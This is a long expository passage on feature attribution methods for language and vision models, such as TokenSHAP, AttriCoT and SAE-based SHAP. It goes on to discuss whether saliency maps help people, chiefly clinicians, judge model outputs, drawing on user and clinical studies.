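The second probability is an average over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by the probability the model gives each token. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and the model gives the answer "Paris" a probability of 0.9. With "France" removed, the model might give "France" a probability of 0.2 of filling the gap, and "Paris" a probability of 0.01 for any other country. The average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188, so "France" scores ln(0.9 / 0.188), or about 1.57. If the prompt also mentions the Eiffel Tower, the probability of "France" filling the gap might rise to 0.95, and its score would drop to about 0.05. A pale word may therefore be one that the rest of the prompt already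 implies.

These methods need the model's token probabilities. According to Mindful Modeler, some closed models, such as GPT-5 and Claude, don't provide them, and others provide them only for the most likely tokens.

### Similarity to the original answer

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, avoid the need for probabilities by comparing texts:

1. Run the model on the complete prompt and keep its answer.
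2. Run it again with each token left out in turn, and on a random sample of other subsets.
3. Compare the words in each new answer with those in the original, giving more weight to rare words. The similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for answers with no words in common.
4. For each token, subtract the average similarity without it from the average similarity with it.

If every subset were included, step 4 would give essentially the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally, rather than the Shapley value. Horovicz and Goldshmidt then rescale the scores, which therefore don't add up to a change in the output.

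The choice of similarity also changes what the colours mean. Suppose the original answer is "The drug is safe" and all words have equal weight:

| New answer | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The drug is not safe | 0.89 |
| Yes, patients can take it | 0 |

A prompt token whose removal reverses the answer would get less credit than one whose removal only rewords it. Blue also means something different in a TokenSHAP plot than in a plot of log probabilities, where a blue token makes the answer less likely. In TokenSHAP, it means that answers to prompts containing the token were on average less like the original answer than answers to prompts without it, whatever the reason.

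Comparing the embeddings of answers instead of their words can reduce the effect of rewording. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) uses such comparisons to score the objects in a picture by their effect on a model's written response.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts. TokenSHAP scored the original words 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. Random scores, which can't distinguish the two kinds of word, still produced a gap of 0.017, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be due to chance.

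### Answers that vary by chance

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that Shapley values may then fail to satisfy completeness. For example, a two-word prompt might have a similarity of 0 with neither word, 1 with both and 0.5 with only the second. With only the first word, one run gives 0.6 and another gives 0.4. If the software uses 0.6 to calculate the first word's value and 0.4 to calculate the second's, each word gets 0.55, and the total is 1.10 instead of the 1 that completeness requires.

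Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by storing the first output for each subset and reusing it, but the scores still depend on that random first output. If the stored similarity is 0.6, the words get 0.55 and 0.45, and if it is 0.4, they get 0.45 and 0.55. Both pairs add up to 1, but a different word gets the higher score.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* samples many answers instead. It replaces one token with another of similar meaning and checks whether answers to the two prompts differ more than repeated answers to the same prompt do. In one of its examples, a model's legal advice changed with the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

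### Tracing one word of the answer

A reader may want the source of a single date or name. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores every token of the supplied documents together with the model's internal representation of the text before it. To explain a token in the answer, the method finds the stored tokens with the most similar preceding text and predicts the next token by a vote among them. The value function is 1 if the vote produces the answer's token and 0 otherwise. This makes exact Shapley values practical to compute, and Xiao and colleagues report 11 to 23 percent better accuracy than earlier methods on two datasets.

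However, these values explain the vote, not the language model's own output. The method's formula can give a positive value only to a copy of the answer's token. If a document says that a bridge opened in 1910 and a tunnel two years later, and the model answers "1912", no token in the document can be red. The method is therefore better suited to finding a quoted fact than to explaining a calculation.

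### From the prompt through the reasoning to the answer

Written reasoning adds an intermediate stage. Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 boxes of 12 eggs and breaks 6. The model writes "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 6 = 30" and answers "30". Hiding "12" might have these effects:

| Input | Probability of "30" |
|---|---|
| Complete prompt and reasoning | 0.98 |
| "12" hidden, written reasoning kept | 0.97 |
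| "12" hidden, reasoning written again | 0.05 |

When the reasoning stays fixed, the model can copy the answer from it, so the direct attribution of "12" is close to zero. The answer still depends on "12", because the model needed it to write "36". A plot of the final answer alone would therefore leave the most important number in the prompt almost colourless. Having the model rewrite its reasoning measures the whole effect, but this takes many runs because the reasoning varies by chance.

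*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method for measuring how earlier parts of a single text affect later ones. AttriCoT divides the prompt and the output into units such as sentences. It deletes one unit at a time, records the change in the average log probability of each later unit, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units, because each run measures the effects on all later units.

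AttriCoT was tested on four open reasoning models by deleting the highest-ranked units and measuring the fall in log probability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AttriCoT scored 3 to 19 percent higher than its closest competitor, Thought Anchors. Asking a language model to rank the steps worked much worse. The test favours AttriCoT because it measures the same kind of change that AttriCoT uses to rank units, while Thought Anchors measures changes in the probabilities of all possible tokens.

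Wei and colleagues then divided the average attribution of the prompt's units by the average for all earlier units. On GSM8K, the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, this ratio started high and gradually fell. It began to rise again roughly 20 to 40 percent of the way through the output and peaked between 50 and 80 percent, with the peak coming later for the logic puzzles. They interpret this rise as the model checking its answer against the question, but they have not yet tested this.

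Part of the rise could come from how the ratio is calculated. Suppose two prompt units have attributions of 0.4 each, and so do four earlier reasoning steps. The ratio is 1. Later there are 20 earlier steps, but only four have nonzero attributions, still 0.4 each. The overall average is now 2.4 / 22, or about 0.11, so the ratio is 3.7, although the prompt's attributions haven't changed. The prompt's share of the total attribution is one third in both cases. Wei and colleagues found a similar but less clear pattern with that measure.

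They also point out that a weighted sum can't represent interactions and that deleting one unit at a time is a simple test. That test can miss steps that repeat each other. Even correct attributions describe only how one piece of text affects another. Wei and colleagues note that earlier studies found that models given a wrong hint can write elaborate false justifications for their answers.

### When the answer is already fixed

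Models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They recorded its confidence, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer, and called the sentence that raised it most the commitment boundary. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, that sentence typically raised confidence 4.6 times as much as the sentence with the second largest rise.

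The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Later sentences often expressed doubt or rechecked the result, but the answer stayed the same.

To test the two parts of the reasoning, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The table gives the share of cases in which the answer survived:

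| Numbers changed | Before the boundary | After the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because changing the early numbers also cut off everything after the boundary, while changing the late ones left the correct early part for the model to use. Changing the late numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the later text can influence the answer even if it normally adds nothing. Later text that leaves the answer unchanged isn't necessarily useless either, since it may be a recheck that found no mistake.

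Scalena and colleagues kept only cases where reasoning helped. They dropped questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning and questions where reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5. Their percentages therefore don't apply to easy questions, where the answer may be fixed before the reasoning starts.

Repetition after the boundary can make an attribution plot misleading. If later sentences repeat the result of the decisive sentence, hiding that sentence may have little effect on the final answer, and the plot may highlight a repetition instead. If the late rise in reliance on the prompt does come from checking, some prompt tokens may also strongly affect the reasoning text after they have stopped affecting the answer. The two studies used different models, so nobody has yet tested this combination directly.

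### Context or prior knowledge

A language model can also answer from what it learned in training, even when the prompt contains the same fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly describes a command in the pandas programming library. If the model already knows the command, deleting the passage changes little, so the passage gets a low attribution, just as an irrelevant passage would.

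The researchers fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. For each of 1,987 questions, they built a context with three passages from that collection and three from another collection held out of the fine-tuning. Four attribution methods, including TokenShapley, scored the passages, and the researchers added rules to turn the scores into a guess about which collection each passage came from. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

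This is a demanding use of the scores, because the methods were not designed to identify sources and the researchers wrote the rules themselves. The correct labels also record where each passage came from, not where the model got its answer. A fine-tuned model might still take a fact from the prompt even if that fact was in its training data.

Fine-tuning also changed the ranking of passages. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models' rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the same fact. But an attribution that measures the text's effect on the output should fall when the model no longer depends on the text. Someone checking whether a citation supports a claim therefore needs a different score from someone asking what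 changed the output.

Changing a passage can reveal more than deleting it. If someone replaces a date in the passage with a false one and the answer repeats the false date, the model took the date from the context. Running the model without any context shows whether it could have answered from memory, but not which source it used when both were available.

### Attributions for features inside the model

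Written reasoning may leave out part of what determines an answer, so some researchers attribute outputs to features inside the network instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts a model's internal numbers into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used one with 32,768 features on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*.

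They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They used SHAP to attribute each classifier's output to the features. They then tested 116 features by steering, which means strengthening one feature inside GPT-2 and measuring the change in its output. Their output measure was the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

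The table shows the rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP value and the size of its steering effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed corrected for the number of tests, because when many tests are run, some appear to succeed by chance.

| Where they steered | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | 0.24, passes correction | 0.21, fails |
| Last token only | 0.26, passes | 0.28, passes |

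When every token was steered, no method passed any test for the neural network. Steering only the last token is the fairer comparison, because the SHAP values describe the features at that token, but the correlations are modest even then. SHAP, integrated gradients and a variant of gradient times input agreed better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the effects of steering.

The sign of a feature's average SHAP value didn't predict whether strengthening the feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful". Averaging probably explains much of this. For the linear classifier, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average activity in the test sentences and in the reference sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so the difference should be near zero and its sign should be mostly due to chance. SHAP values for single sentences contained some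 information about direction, but their correlations with the effect of removing a feature were only about 0.14 and 0.09 among active features.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, or deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence. After an addition, SHAP was fairly good at ranking the features whose activity had changed above the others (0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but after a deletion it was close to chance (0.52).

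They caution that they studied only one model, one layer and one task, and that they chose the steering strength using one measure but judged it using another. In ten repeats with 20 random features each, no result remained significant after correction. They also used SHAP to explain the classifiers, which were right about three quarters of the time, but used steering to test GPT-2. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from differences between the classifiers and GPT-2 rather than errors in SHAP.

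### Training a model to match its map

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use attribution maps to train a vision-language model. To make a map, they split a token's logit into the direct contributions of earlier tokens and keep the positive ones from the image. To include the written reasoning, they multiply the attention from image to reasoning by the attention from reasoning to answer, so the map shows only influence that passes through the reasoning.

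People had drawn a box around the part of each training picture needed to answer the question. The model got a reward for a correct answer, another for the right format and a third equal to the share of the map inside the box. On test pictures, the average shares for Qwen2.5-VL-7B were as follows:

| Training | Share of map inside the box |
|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% |
| After training on written examples | 23.7% |
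| With rewards for answers and format | 25.3% |
| With the map reward too | 30.1% |

Less than half of the total improvement came with the map reward. The model trained with it also did 1.5 percent better than the one without it, on average across nine benchmarks. With the map reward alone, average accuracy was only 0.6 percent lower than with all three rewards.

The accuracy gain is evidence that the training helped, but the improved map is not independent evidence that the model now relies on the right region. Training can raise the reward by changing what the model uses or by changing how the influence appears in the map. Suppose the box directly contributes 2 to a logit and the background directly contributes 3, so 40 percent of the map is in the box. If the background's influence reaches the answer through other tokens after training, the map includes only the box's 2 and puts 100 percent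 in the box, even though the model relies on the background as much as before.

Gong and colleagues justify leaving out indirect contributions by citing earlier studies that found them to be small. Those studies didn't examine models trained to score well on this map. The map did as well as or better than most alternatives in deletion and insertion tests, but these used a smaller Qwen model before the new training, so they can't show whether the map remained faithful afterwards.

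The boxes also mark what people consider relevant, so maps that look plausible to people get a higher reward. A map that showed the model relying on a shortcut in the background would lower the reward, so training could remove the shortcut from the map while the model kept using it. To check for this, researchers would have to alter the background and the boxed region of the images separately and compare the effects on the trained model's answers.

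## Do highlighted images help people judge a model?

Even a faithful map is of little use if the viewer learns nothing about the model from it. Deletion tests and planted cues can't show whether viewers learn anything, because they don't require anyone to use the maps. Researchers have therefore asked people to do tasks with and without maps. Many recent studies involve doctors, because medical software often includes such overlays.

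### Overlays in medicine

Many of the large companies that sell chest X-ray software mark the suspected disease on the image, according to *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021). In dermatology, *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers that used explanations in AI tools for skin cancer. Seventeen used image-based explanations, and seven of those used Grad-CAM.

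Some overlays on pathology images are segmentations rather than attribution maps. For example, the tool in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) draws segmentation overlays on prostate biopsies. A segmentation shows the model's prediction for each area of tissue, whereas an attribution map is meant to explain a prediction about the whole image.

Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* gives the usual reason for using heat maps, which is that they could help doctors see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones. *PancDS in Real‐World Practice* (2026), which presents a tool for reading pancreas scans, uses Grad-CAM to "demystify decision-making processes". That is a strong claim, because Grad-CAM can highlight areas that have no effect on the model's output.

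### Is the model's answer right?

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, showed 320 members of the public photographs with a label and a confidence score from a ResNet-34 classifier. People had to decide whether each label was right. One group saw nothing else, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

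| Shown with the label and confidence score | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map from an object finder | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the model's confidence. The object finder is a separate network that highlights the most noticeable object without using the classifier. On everyday photographs, the three kinds of map did about equally well. On dog images, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar pictures than with no explanation.

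The test was unusually hard, since two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of them because the researchers had subtly altered the photographs to fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated results for a normal mix of unaltered photographs. On that mix, the classifier alone, accepting any label above a fixed confidence threshold, was right 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8 percent, and people who also saw a map reached up to 88.8 percent. The object finder's map helped too, so the benefit may have come from pointing out the object rather than from explaining the classifier. For dogs, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone.

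The study provides little evidence about Shapley plots. Nguyen and colleagues tried SHAP, integrated gradients and plain gradients in a pilot, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

### What will the model answer next?

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps teach people how a model behaves. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. They saw maps only while studying, because a map shown during the test could give the answer away. About 240 people took part in each of three experiments:

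- A model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
- A model told apart the leaves of two plant families that people can't separate by shape.
- A ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

These are the average shares of correct predictions over the three rounds:

| Shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 62% | 75% | 60% |
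| Map that ignores the model | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the husky model's output, and gradients and SmoothGrad helped with the leaves. None of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. A map that ignored the model did not help here, although the object finder's map did in Nguyen and colleagues' study. The tasks probably explain the difference. Checking a label requires knowing what is in the picture, but people predicting a model's output need to know what the model relies on.

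When a model uses the background, the location of the red patches nearly reveals its rule. A patch on a fox's ear doesn't show which feature of the ear matters. Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes. This fits their explanation, but there were only three tasks, and they differed in other ways.

They also found that methods with better deletion scores were not more useful to people, and may have been slightly less useful. A map can be too complicated for people to learn from even when it is faithful to the model.

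### Four maps side by side

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one, people saw a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map for the model's answer and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers left out the species names so that people had to rely on the map. People accepted 72 percent of the correct answers and 67 percent of the wrong ones.

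Comparing maps for several possible answers might make errors easier to spot. In another study, people saw four maps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible species. They picked the species they thought was correct and also guessed which one the model had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Task with Grad-CAM maps | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
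| Pick the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Pick the model's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the model was wrong, people who saw contrasting maps could often tell which species it had chosen, but they were no better than chance at identifying the correct one.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions and predicts the class whose map has the highest total. People only had to find the reddest of the four maps to know the model's choice. They picked the right map 50.4 percent of the time when the model was right and 30.0 percent when it was wrong. BagNet's maps are faithful because they show the numbers that the network adds up, so the difficulty was in reading them.

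### Agreement with radiologists

If a map marks the same area as a radiologist, doctors may take this as a sign that the map is correct. Saporta and colleagues measured this agreement for ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group outlined them again to show how closely experts agree. The researchers then turned maps from seven methods into outlines.

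They scored each outline by its intersection over union, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If two outlines of 100 pixels each share 50 pixels, the score is 50 / 150, or about 0.33. They also recorded how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the first radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. On average, though, its overlap score was 27 percent lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its brightest point fell inside the outline 29 percent less often than the point those radiologists chose. It did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, perhaps partly because each cell of its coarse grid covers about 140 by 140 pixels of an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide. For two findings, however, its overlap was better than the radiologists'.

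The model was very good at detecting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36 percent of the time. Saporta and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from such a result whether the model or the map is at fault. The greyhound map in Molnar's textbook has the same problem.

High agreement is ambiguous too. The score measures a map's plausibility, because it compares the map with a radiologist's outline and not with the model. A map that copied the outline would score perfectly for any model, even an untrained one. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026) reports a cancer case in which the map overlapped the marked lesion but the model gave cancer a probability of only 0.087. A doctor who checked only the map's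 location would have been reassured, even though the model rated cancer unlikely.

The overlap between a heat map and the abnormality may still help show whether a model's answer is right. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that four algorithms for diagnosing bowel polyps were more often correct when more of the heat map lay on the polyp. Saporta and colleagues found that overlap tended to rise with the model's confidence, so a doctor might learn little more from a map that misses the polyp than from a confidence score. Researchers still use Saporta and colleagues' outlines, for example in *MedicalPatchNet* (2026), which compares the maps of a new chest X-ray model with Grad-CAM's.

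### Studies with clinicians

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call this evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

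One of the most favourable recent results is weak by that standard. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and they read about 25 percent faster. But they had already seen each scan when they read it with the map, which may explain part of the gain. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) has the same problem, because its six intensive-care doctors judged each X-ray without the heat map and then immediately looked at it again with the map.

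A better comparison is between AI with explanations and AI without them. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) compared 76 dermatologists' diagnoses of 16 skin images when they used a standard AI system and when they used one that gave explanations. The explanations raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for melanomas and harmless moles, by 2.8 percentage points. These explanations were detailed and designed for dermatologists, so a plain heat map might not have had the same effect.

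Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for injuries or disease in X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants judged each image, saw an AI's heat map and judged the image again, and later saw the AI's diagnosis with a percentage confidence. The study deliberately used a poor AI, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, no better than always answering "no pathology".

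The feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or, among students, when the X-ray showed pathology. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, which suggests they noticed some of its faults. But each person saw only three examinations, and no group looked at the images twice without AI.

### When a map supports a wrong answer

Doctors may follow a computer's advice when their own judgement would have been better, which researchers call automation bias. A highlighted image could make this worse because it looks like evidence. For example, a red patch on a cloudy area of lung could lead a doctor to see pneumonia there, even if the cloudiness has another cause.

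People accepted 67 percent of the wrong bird labels, but this is only weak evidence that the maps made them accept more, because the study had no group without maps and people might have agreed with the model anyway. Nguyen and colleagues included a group without explanations, and found that people who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, except that the object finder's map made people reject more.

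A higher average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 scans, and a doctor who rejects its answer always gives the opposite one:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 80 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 86 |
| With maps | 88 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 90 |

In this invented example, the maps make the doctor more accurate overall but double the number of AI errors that reach patients. If the AI later becomes less accurate, for instance at another hospital, the maps could do more harm than good.

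In a randomized study published in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested how biased models affected clinicians diagnosing the cause of breathing failure in nine written patient cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

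These explanations did reveal the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians apparently did not see this as a reason to distrust the prediction, or did not act on it. In Colin and colleagues' study, many people did learn that the husky model used the background. But they saw 15 examples from one model and had no other task, whereas the clinicians had a patient to diagnose.

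### Confidence scores and a first look without AI

Showing people how uncertain a model is can help them more than showing an attribution map. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, participants judging altered photographs of dogs caught the most errors when they saw only the model's confidence score. Adding a map or similar pictures made them agree with more of the wrong labels. A confidence score has to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time.

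In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026), surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest satisfaction score of the explanations they tried. One objected that a map shows where the AI is looking but "not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others preferred certainty maps because saliency maps emphasised obvious structures over the boundary areas where surgery is most dangerous. These opinions don't show that certainty maps make operations safer.

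*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* (2026), a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that pathologists judge a slide before they see any AI output. It also recommends overlays they can switch off, calibrated probabilities, and a record of each time they overrule the AI. A first look without AI is not enough by itself. Rainey and colleagues' participants had one, and the feedback still did not help when the AI was wrong.

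### Explanation or validation?

In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) concludes that relying on methods such as LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP may be worse than not using them. Galinkin cites Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), who argue that marking a region of a scan doesn't tell a doctor what in that region the model used. Galinkin argues that if doctors also tend to defer to the computer, their supervision is at best a formality.

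The alternative is to test whether a tool improves care. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before trusting an AI tool, including which decision the tool changes, whether researchers studied similar patients, how it performs on outcomes that matter and what happens when it is wrong. None is about explaining a single prediction. A tool can produce convincing maps without helping anyone, so the better evidence is a good trial, which can show that patients do better with the tool even if nobody knows how it works.

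Saporta and colleagues write that maps have helped people develop and understand models, and that clinics use them for quality control, but that they are not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions. Past cases support this distinction. Maps gave researchers the first hint that a COVID-19 classifier relied on markers at the edge of X-rays, and they helped people identify the husky model's rule. A developer can follow up such a hint by comparing hundreds of maps, editing images and retraining the model, which a doctor with one patient usually can't do.

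Validation does not replace this search for the cause of a problem, and validating the software alone is not enough. The study of the prostate biopsy tool compared its output with pathologists' diagnoses but did not test pathologists using the overlays, so it can't show whether the overlays help or mislead them. Justifying the use of maps by doctors requires a trial that compares doctors who see the AI's answer and a map with doctors who see the answer alone. The trial must include enough wrong answers to measure how often each group accepts them.
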